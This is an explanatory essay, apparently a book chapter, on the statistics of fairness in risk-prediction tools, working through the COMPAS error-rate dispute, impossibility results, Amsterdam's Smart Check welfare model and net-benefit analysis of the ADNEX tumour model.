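ProPublica based its accusation on error rates normalised by outcome. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag 28 per cent of the Black defendants and 48 per cent of the white ones. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants who were not rearrested were three times as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who were not rearrested.

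Northpointe based its reply on the rates normalised by prediction. Flags were correct for 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants, so a flag meant roughly the same for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity and finds that COMPAS has it at any threshold of 5 or more. Northpointe also pointed to the similar AUCs, which it called "accuracy equity".

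The negative predictive values differ more. Police rearrested 35 per cent of the unflagged Black defendants and 29 per cent of the unflagged white defendants. By this measure, any unfairness in the labels favoured Black defendants, which is the opposite of what ProPublica alleged.

The most useful normalisation depends on who is using it. A judge with a flagged defendant in court needs the PPV, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged anyway.

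### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was not an accident of how Northpointe built COMPAS. For any model and any threshold,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where p is the prevalence. This is the formula for PPV from the worked example, solved for the false positive rate.

The Broward counts fit as follows.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
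|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.23 |

The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in prevalence, 1.38 from the difference in sensitivity, and 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalences, the group with the higher prevalence must have the higher false positive rate, unless every flag is correct, in which case both rates are zero.

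In theory, a developer can make any two of the three rates match, but the third will then differ. Each of the lower three rows of the next table shows the third rate calculated for Black defendants when the other two equal those of white defendants.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 52% | 23% | 59% |
| Black defendants, actual | 72% | 45% | 63% |
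| Black defendants, sensitivity and PPV matched | 52% | 38% | 59% |
| Black defendants, false positive rate and PPV matched | 32% | 23% | 59% |
| Black defendants, sensitivity and false positive rate matched | 52% | 23% | 70% |

If the false positive rate and the PPV both had to match between groups, COMPAS could catch only about 30 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend, as Chouldechova also calculates. This is worse than cancelling nearly half of Black defendants' existing flags at random, which would lower the false positive rate just as far and catch 38 per cent of the reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks the best option, at least in some cases, may be to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. A higher threshold for Black defendants could produce rates close to those in the last row of the table.

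Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result that doesn't depend on a threshold. Scores can meet three conditions at once only if they predict perfectly or the two groups have the same prevalence. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too.

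Suppose positives have an average score of a, and negatives b, in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its prevalence p, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b. This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their prevalences must be equal unless a = 1 and b = 0, which means every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

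Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalences. With prevalences of 51 and 39 per cent, no realistic improvement to COMPAS could have satisfied both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's. The theorem applies to predictions by human judges as well as software.

### Equal AUCs at a shared threshold

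A group's AUC depends only on how its positives rank against its own negatives. Adding two points to every score in one group would leave both groups' AUCs unchanged, but more of that group's members, including more of its negatives, would cross a shared threshold.

The same thing can happen when nobody has tampered with the scores. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and everyone in them has a risk of either 70 or 30 per cent. Each person's score is their true risk, and a court flags anyone at 50 per cent or above.

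| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 70 per cent risk, all flagged | 700 | 300 |
| People at 30 per cent risk, none flagged | 300 | 700 |
| True positives | 490 | 210 |
| False positives | 210 | 90 |
| False negatives | 90 | 210 |
| True negatives | 210 | 490 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 16% |

The two groups have identical AUCs and PPVs, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

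The Broward figures follow a similar pattern. If the scores of positives and negatives in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, the error rates imply AUCs of 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. The threshold is 0.13 standard deviations above the mean score of Black negatives and 0.72 above that of white negatives. This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations is the same size as the gap Chouldechova found between the two groups' scores overall.

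Officials have nevertheless used similar AUCs as evidence of fairness. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) discusses PATTERN, a tool the US Department of Justice uses to assess people in federal prisons. A prisoner's risk category affects access to some resources and the chance to earn credits towards early release. In 2020 the department called PATTERN neutral because racial groups had nearly equal AUCs. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reject that inference because AUC does not show who ends up in which category. The department has moved the category thresholds several times, partly to reduce racial disparities, and these changes cannot affect the AUC.

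They also criticise the department for calling PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other tools based on AUCs that were about 15 per cent higher. The percentage has no clear meaning, because even random scores have an AUC of 0.5. A higher AUC also does not guarantee fewer errors. In one of their examples, two models rank the same ten people. The model with an AUC of 0.84 classifies 60 per cent of them correctly at the chosen threshold, while the model with an AUC of 0.64 classifies 80 per cent correctly.

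One of their calculations understates PATTERN's error rate. They estimate that its score for violent reoffending, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, misclassifies about 7.5 per cent of people. The formula assumes that all misclassifications are equally likely, which is unrealistic for a ranking. In the department's data, 15 per cent of people had a new arrest for violence, so flagging nobody would misclassify 15 per cent. Under the normal assumption, even the best threshold for a model with that AUC would misclassify about 14 per cent.

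*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies that many of these concerns would apply to any metric, not just AUC. The Broward data support this. PPVs were also nearly equal across races, so reporting PPV instead of AUC would still have left out the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica complained about.

### Does an unequal false positive rate show bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it does not. A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread among its members as well as on how they are scored. In the example with groups A and B, every score was correct and the court applied one threshold to everyone. The false positive rates differed only because group A had more people at 70 per cent risk. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the error rates average over everyone above or below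 the threshold, including people far from it.

Equalising the false positive rates would require the court to treat people with the same risk differently. It could release some people in group A at 70 per cent risk while detaining people in group B at the same risk, or detain people in group B at 30 per cent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold on the best available estimate of risk. They argue that a court using any other rule could switch to a single threshold and detain fewer people without reducing public safety. Their criticism of false positive rates applies equally to Northpointe's defence, since PPV and AUC also depend on how risk is spread within each group.

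This argument holds only if scores reflect people's actual risk, and COMPAS scores do not always do so. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that fewer than half of the Broward women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A shared threshold therefore treats women more harshly than men with the same risk. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but ProPublica reported that Broward County did not use it.

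COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, so the objection is stronger for race. But calibration does not rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants who live in riskier areas.

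The best reply to the objection is that wrongly detaining a defendant who would not have reoffended does just as much harm when many others with a similar record would have. Kleinberg and colleagues had already written that negatives in the higher-scoring group (here, defendants who would not reoffend) "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Chouldechova had also worked out how that burden adds up. If a flag raises a penalty from a minimum to a maximum, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between two groups by

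(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

In Broward the difference in false positive rates was 21 percentage points. If each flag meant 100 extra days in jail, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would spend an average of 21 more days there than white defendants. More serious records explain only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

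The objection is right that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of a biased score, but that doesn't mean a court can ignore the gap when it decides what a flag should lead to. A court could use a different threshold for each group, though it would have to choose which error rate to equalise, as Amsterdam later had to do with a welfare fraud model. It could also detain fewer flagged people, or use the flag to offer help. The federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which Chouldechova mentions, is meant to direct people to services that reduce their risk. When a flag leads to help, a false positive means some unnecessary support, which is much easier to justify than unnecessary jail.

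### The score for violent reoffending

COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, which is much rarer than reoffending in general. ProPublica followed 6,454 defendants for two years and counted new arrests for murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 389 | 273 | 77 |
| False positives | 1,597 | 1,043 | 380 |
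| False negatives | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| True negatives | 4,121 | 1,692 | 1,679 |
| Prevalence | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 62% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 38% | 18% |
| PPV | 20% | 21% | 17% |

ProPublica called the COMPAS score "remarkably unreliable" in forecasting violent crime. Four in five of its predictions of violent crime were wrong, and the false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS classified 70 per cent of defendants correctly, while flagging nobody would have been correct for 89 per cent.

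But the violent score ranked people about as well as the general one. Its AUC was 0.65 and its likelihood ratio was 1.89, compared with 0.64 and 1.94 for the general score. Its PPV was lower, at 20 per cent against 61, almost entirely because violent reoffending was rarer. The odds before a flag were 0.13 for violence and 0.82 for reoffending in general. Even a perfect ranking would have had a PPV of only 37 per cent with this many flags, because COMPAS flagged 1,986 people and only 736 people in the whole sample reoffended violently.

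The flags carried some information, since 20 per cent of flagged defendants had a new arrest for violence, compared with 8 per cent of unflagged ones. A judge could reasonably use that difference to decide whom to supervise more closely, but it would be a serious mistake to read the flag as a prediction that the defendant will be violent.

Violence is rarer still in the shorter period before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, reports that between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants are arrested for a new violent felony in most American jurisdictions. At 3 per cent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for half of its flags to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. The estimate for COMPAS's "high risk" flag is 4.3, from a Broward sample in which 17.3 per cent of people were positives. At a prevalence of 3 per cent,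 that ratio would give a PPV of 12 per cent.

Pollanen converts such figures into a "number needed to detain", which is one divided by the PPV. With a PPV of 12 per cent, a court would have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it does not change how people are ranked. A much higher threshold might raise the likelihood ratio, but the tool would flag very few people and miss most of the violent offences.

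The "wall" in Pollanen's title is Bayes' rule solved for the likelihood ratio, so it is correct. The 50 per cent benchmark is more open to dispute. Pollanen borrows it from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and does not claim that the law on detention requires it. The right figure depends on how much harm detention does compared with the crime it prevents. Still, few people would call 12 per cent a sound basis for jailing someone who has not been convicted.

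### Rearrest and reoffending

All of these rates use new arrests as a proxy for new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some defendants counted as negatives probably reoffended without being caught, so some of the false positives may have been correct predictions.

This matters more if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Suppose 60 per cent of each group in Broward reoffended, and police arrested 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The records would then show prevalences of 51 and 39 per cent, the same as in the actual data. Policing would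 account for the whole difference, and a score calibrated to arrests would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

There is no evidence that the true figures were anything like this, but the arrest records that both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on cannot rule it out. The impossibility results still hold mathematically, but they apply to the prevalence of the recorded outcome, which here is arrest. If the groups had reoffended equally often, a score that predicted offences could in principle have met all of the conditions.

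Developers often try to avoid the problem by predicting arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less affected by differences in policing. But violence is rare, so most flags will be wrong. A court therefore has to choose between predicting a common outcome that is recorded badly and a rarer one that is recorded better but is much harder to predict.

Heavier policing can also distort a score's inputs. Many tools count past arrests, pending charges and similar items, and people in heavily policed areas collect more of these whether or not they go on to commit violence. Pollanen models a tool that uses ten such markers in two groups, both with a prevalence of 3 per cent. Each marker is present in 15 per cent of the negatives in the less policed group and 35 per cent of the negatives in the more policed group, while the positives in both groups are alike.

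| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

In this model, the gap in error rates does not come from any difference in risk, and recalibration cannot remove it, because people who pose little danger have the same markers as dangerous people. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. When Pollanen allowed positives in the more policed group to have more markers too, the PPV in the less policed group was still about five times that in the more policed group, rather than six times.

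The evidence that this happens in practice is much weaker. In Pollanen's Broward sample, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. Those figures are consistent with the model, but also with a real difference in how risk is distributed in the two groups.

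## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the burden of false positives

The city of Amsterdam chose which error rate to equalise while it was still developing Smart Check, a model for identifying welfare applications likely to be wrong. COMPAS, by contrast, was already in use in courts when ProPublica and Northpointe began arguing about its error rates. Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, retrained it, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Much of the evidence comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, published by Lighthouse Reports, explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals.

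### What a flag meant for an applicant

Smart Check scored each new application using 15 data points about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It did not use sex, age or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

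An investigator can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. These steps can delay money the applicant needs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, as saying that this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people". By his figures, more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, so caseworkers' own flags have a PPV below 50 per cent.

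A missed error can also hurt the applicant, because people who receive too much must pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

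Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Choosing which error rate to equalise

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four rates for the first version of the model, separately for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. These rates determine each group's full confusion matrix, shown here per 1,000 people. A positive is someone whose application needed investigation.

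| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives | 393 | 226 |
| Prevalence | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positives, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate, as a share of negatives | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
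| Sensitivity, as a share of positives | 44% | 59% |

The false positive rate is 70 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants. Dividing the same false positives by the total number of people in each group reduces the difference to 29 per cent, and dividing them by the number of flags makes Dutch applicants the worse-treated group.

Amsterdam chose to equalise false positives as a share of everyone in each group, a measure Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted every group to bear that harm equally. It decided against equalising the share of flags that are wrong because it thought this mostly measured the model's efficiency.

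The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who are negatives. If prevalence differs between two groups, equalising either the false positive share or the false positive rate leaves the other unequal. To bring the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch share of 13.7 per cent, the city would need a false positive rate of 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. The groups would then carry the same burden per head, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were non-Dutch would be about 30 per cent more likely to face an investigation. Such applicants might reasonably prefer the city to equalise the false positive rate.

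The city's measure is easier to calculate in practice because it requires only the number of applicants and the outcomes of the investigations. The false positive rate also requires the number of negatives among the unflagged applicants, whom nobody investigates.

### How well the first model ranked people

In the matrix above, the model correctly classifies 60 per cent of Dutch applicants and 58 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been correct slightly more often. Under the normal assumption used for COMPAS, the rates in the matrix imply AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.61, slightly lower than those of COMPAS.

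These figures probably understate how well the model would rank ordinary applicants. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, so prevalences of 47 and 60 per cent must come from a selected group. That group resembles the training data, about 3,400 past investigations, of which more than half were labelled as justified. Caseworkers already found those people suspicious, so they are hard to tell apart, as intensive care patients are for a sepsis alarm.

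The Pulitzer Center article also reports that internal tests of the retrained model showed a "20% improvement in accuracy" over caseworkers. That could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more than the caseworkers' accuracy, and "accuracy" could refer to all applications or just the flagged ones. Without the counts, readers can infer little from the figure about how many people the model would wrongly flag.

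### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The false positive share was about 30 per cent higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. The model was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

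The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two groups. A common method of setting such weights is to take the size each group would have if nationality and outcome were unrelated, and divide it by the group's actual size. Suppose the data held 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and 450 of the Western applicants and 600 of the non-Western ones had needed investigation.

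| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, positive | 450 | 1.17 | 525 |
| Western, negative | 550 | 0.86 | 475 |
| Non-Western, positive | 600 | 0.88 | 525 |
| Non-Western, negative | 400 | 1.19 | 475 |

Overall, 52.5 per cent of the 2,000 cases are positives, so each group should have 525, and after weighting both do. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the total weighted error, in which a missed Western positive counts for more than a missed non-Western one.

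Smart Check did not use applicants' nationality, but some of its 15 data points could still be related to it. If non-Western applicants had more past addresses, the model could learn to treat several addresses as suspicious partly because those applicants tended to have them. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the outcome, so such indirect clues are less useful for prediction.

Reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, as intended. The gap between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it. When officials later reran the analysis for the reporters, the results were similar to those in the city's bias report, but the differences were too large to be rounding errors.

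### Why closing one gap moved others

Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. A simpler correction shows how this can happen. Suppose the city had kept the first model and raised the threshold only for non-Dutch applicants, until their false positive share matched that of Dutch applicants. Under the normal assumption, the rates would change as follows.

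| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 35% | 53% | 43% |
| False positives, as a share of the group | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| False positive rate, as a share of negatives | 26% | 44% | 34% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Flags were already more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, and a stricter threshold makes them correct slightly more often, so that gap grows while the other three shrink. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. That claim is stronger than the impossibility results behind the COMPAS dispute, which rule out making all the rates equal but not narrowing several gaps at once. A model that ranked people better could narrow all the gaps.

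Reweighting can also affect groups that nobody was considering. Full-time parents, for whom the city had not checked its results, already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew after reweighting. Because the weights applied to whole cases, they could also change what the model learned about sex, age and parenthood. For example, if parents were common among the Western positives, giving those cases more weight would make the model associate parenthood with higher risk.

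Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that even if the model became fair to migrants on average, it might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Checking every combination would soon leave too few people in each group to measure anything.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model. The disparities returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The comparisons below concern who was more likely to be wrongly flagged. The 30 per cent figure uses everyone in each group as the denominator, and the other figures appear to do the same.

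| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Western or non-Western | No figure | Non-Western, by almost 100% | About equal | No figure |
| Women or men | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The pilot was too small to measure such differences well. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 per cent interval would run from 8 per cent less likely to 61 per cent more likely. More false positives would narrow the interval. The pilot's result is a good reason to distrust the earlier claim that the model was fair, but weaker evidence that it was biased against women.

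That may be why accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports calls the model biased. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, officials could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model discriminated.

The city and Lighthouse Reports also disagree about whether the model worked. The city says on its site that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would turn up a real problem barely changed. If so, the number of false positives must have risen. The city could still be right if it meant the share of flags that were wrong. If caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and 60 per cent of those flags are wrong, they wrongly flag 42 people. A model that flags 140 of the same applicants and is wrong about 55 per cent of them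 has a better PPV but wrongly flags 77. For a city trying to spare people needless investigations, the number of people wrongly flagged matters more than the share of flags that are wrong.

### The threshold and the number of investigators

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for the pilot, which is plausible given the training data. In data where half the cases are positives, a calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56 per cent chance of being a positive. If only 7 per cent of live applicants were positives, and the applicants otherwise resembled the past cases, the same score would mean a risk of about 9 per cent, so the threshold would flag some people who were very probably negatives.

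A fixed score threshold does not limit how many people are flagged. An agency with a fixed number of investigators often ranks everyone by score instead and flags as many people from the top as its staff can handle. The threshold is then the score of the last person flagged.

Suppose investigators can handle 500 of 10,000 applications, and the model has an AUC of 0.90, as in the worked example. Only the number of positives varies in the next table.

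| Positives among 10,000 | True positives among 500 flags | False positives | Wrong flags, as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 362 | 138 | 28% |
| 500 | 230 | 270 | 54% |
| 200 | 105 | 395 | 79% |
| 100 | 54 | 446 | 89% |

When there are fewer true cases, the threshold drops and investigators examine people with lower scores to fill the same number of investigations. If the agency with 100 positives had kept the threshold from the first row, it would have flagged only about 190 people. In the other 310 or so investigations, it finds about 18 more positives and needlessly examines more than 290 people. A campaign that reduced errors on applications would therefore make the remaining flags less accurate, unless the agency also cut the number of investigations.

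As with REACH VET, there can also be more flags than cases to find. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. If the city investigated 7 per cent, at least four in seven flagged applications would not be fraudulent. More of the flags could be justified on the city's definition, though, because applications that need investigation are a broader category than fraudulent ones.

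### What past investigations leave out

The city knew the outcome only for people it had investigated. Suppose investigators look at 70 of 1,000 applicants and find a problem with 30. The PPV is 43 per cent, and the false positive share is 4 per cent. But the sensitivity depends on how many of the 930 people nobody looked at had a serious problem. If 1 per cent did, the investigators caught about 76 per cent of all cases, and if 5 per cent did, they caught only 39 per cent. The false positive rate would be a little over 4 per cent either way, because nearly all the unflagged people are negatives.

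A model trained on such data learns about the people caseworkers used to suspect. If caseworkers rarely investigated people with high savings, for instance, the data would contain few examples of what goes wrong in those applications, and the model might keep failing to flag them. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applicants would help, but it would put people through an investigation without any reason to suspect them. With a prevalence of 3 per cent, 300 such investigations would find only about nine cases.

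The recorded outcome is also a judgement. "Needed investigation" covers paperwork mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. This could distort the bias test by making the group that caseworkers treat more harshly appear to get fewer wrongful flags. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group have a serious problem. If caseworkers are stricter with the non-Dutch applicants and judge 60 of their flags to be justified, the records show 50 false positives among the Dutch applicants and 40 among the non-Dutch applicants.

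This may not have happened in Amsterdam, but the possibility makes it hard to interpret the finding that caseworkers wrongly flag Dutch people more often, as well as the pilot result, in which the model seemed to disadvantage Dutch applicants. Equalising the false positive share only helps if "false positive" means the same thing in every group.

### The case for stopping and the case for going on

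In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project. It argued that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control. The developers responded by removing age and other variables, but continued the project. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said that everyone on it had opposed the model and that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

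In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model would discriminate. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions had also shown biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. They are right that ending the project didn't end the unfairness. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

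Recent news gives the defenders some support. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The difference alone doesn't show that officials' judgement was the cause, but it is a good reason to audit human decisions as closely as Amsterdam audited its model.

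Still, bias in the alternative did not justify a new model unless Smart Check also found problems more efficiently, and the pilot produced little evidence that it did. More testing might have fixed the threshold, but a higher threshold would not have improved the ranking or made the labels more reliable. Because the model was weak and a false positive was a serious burden, the city seems to have been right to stop, given the evidence it had.

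Some critics would reject even a much better model. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments using algorithms for risk profiling, and wants governments to stop now rather than wait for the ban (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). De Zwart objected to judging people by data about past behaviour at all, but suggested using the technology to find residents who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. Most of that model's flags might also be wrong, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

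## An ovarian tumour model and the cost of each error

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check partly because needless investigations were a serious burden. None of the city's measures quantified that burden or the benefit of a justified investigation. Medical researchers have a standard measure for weighing such harms against benefits, called net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate it on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use the estimate before an operation to choose between advanced and conservative surgery.

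The data cover 894 women due for surgery, 434 of whom (49 per cent) had a malignant tumour. The model's AUC was 0.91. The outcome is nearly balanced, so rarity causes no difficulties here, but the two errors still differ greatly in harm. A false negative means conservative surgery for a woman with cancer, while a false positive means a bigger operation than a woman with a benign tumour needed. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that imbalance and the unequal harm of errors are separate problems, because prevalence is a fact about the population and the harm of an error depends on the decision.

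Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Each missed positive lowers that sum by one divided by the number of positives, and each false positive lowers it by one divided by the number of negatives. The two errors therefore count almost equally in the ADNEX data, but in the worked example, with 200 positives and 9,800 negatives, a missed positive counts 49 times as much as a false positive. Both ratios come from the class sizes, and nobody chose them to reflect the harm each error does.

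### From the harm of an error to a threshold

Let B be the gain from flagging a positive instead of missing her, and H the harm from flagging a negative instead of leaving her alone. If a woman's probability of cancer is p, flagging her brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at a threshold t where

t/(1 − t) = H/B.

Above t, the expected gain is larger, so she should be flagged. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, derive the same formula by giving each of the four cells of the confusion matrix a value and finding when treatment and no treatment are equally good.

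Doctors often use a threshold of 10 per cent for ADNEX. Of ten women who each have a 10 per cent risk, on average one has cancer and nine do not. Someone who is undecided about operating on these ten must think that the benefit to the one equals the total harm to the nine, so H/B is 1/9. Using this threshold therefore means accepting nine false positives per true positive among women whose risk is right at 10 per cent. The ratio was much lower among all the women ADNEX flagged, with 164 false positives and 414 true positives, or about two for every five, because most of these women had risks well above 10 per cent.

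When Van Calster and colleagues discussed the threshold with clinicians from different countries, the clinicians suggested values from 5 to 40 per cent. A clinician who chooses 5 per cent accepts 19 false positives per true positive, while one who chooses 40 per cent accepts three for every two. Their views of how harmful a false negative is relative to a false positive therefore differ by a factor of almost 13.

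### Net benefit and the decision curve

Once the ratio H/B is fixed, an evaluator can add up the consequences of all the flags. Each true positive counts as 1 and each false positive as −H/B, which equals −t/(1 − t). Dividing by the number of people N gives

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t).

Missed positives need no separate penalty, because each one already reduces the first term. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which a model reaches by flagging all the positives and nobody else. A net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one positive per 100 people with no false positives.

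At a threshold of 10 per cent, ADNEX has a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. This figure is useful mainly in comparison with the net benefit of giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none, which doctors could do without the model. The last row shows ADNEX after Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, with counts calculated from the rates they report.

| | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
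|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 0 | 0 | 51% | 0 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 49% | 0.428 |
| ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 79% | 0.443 |
| ADNEX, recalibrated | 427 | 269 | 69% | 0.444 |

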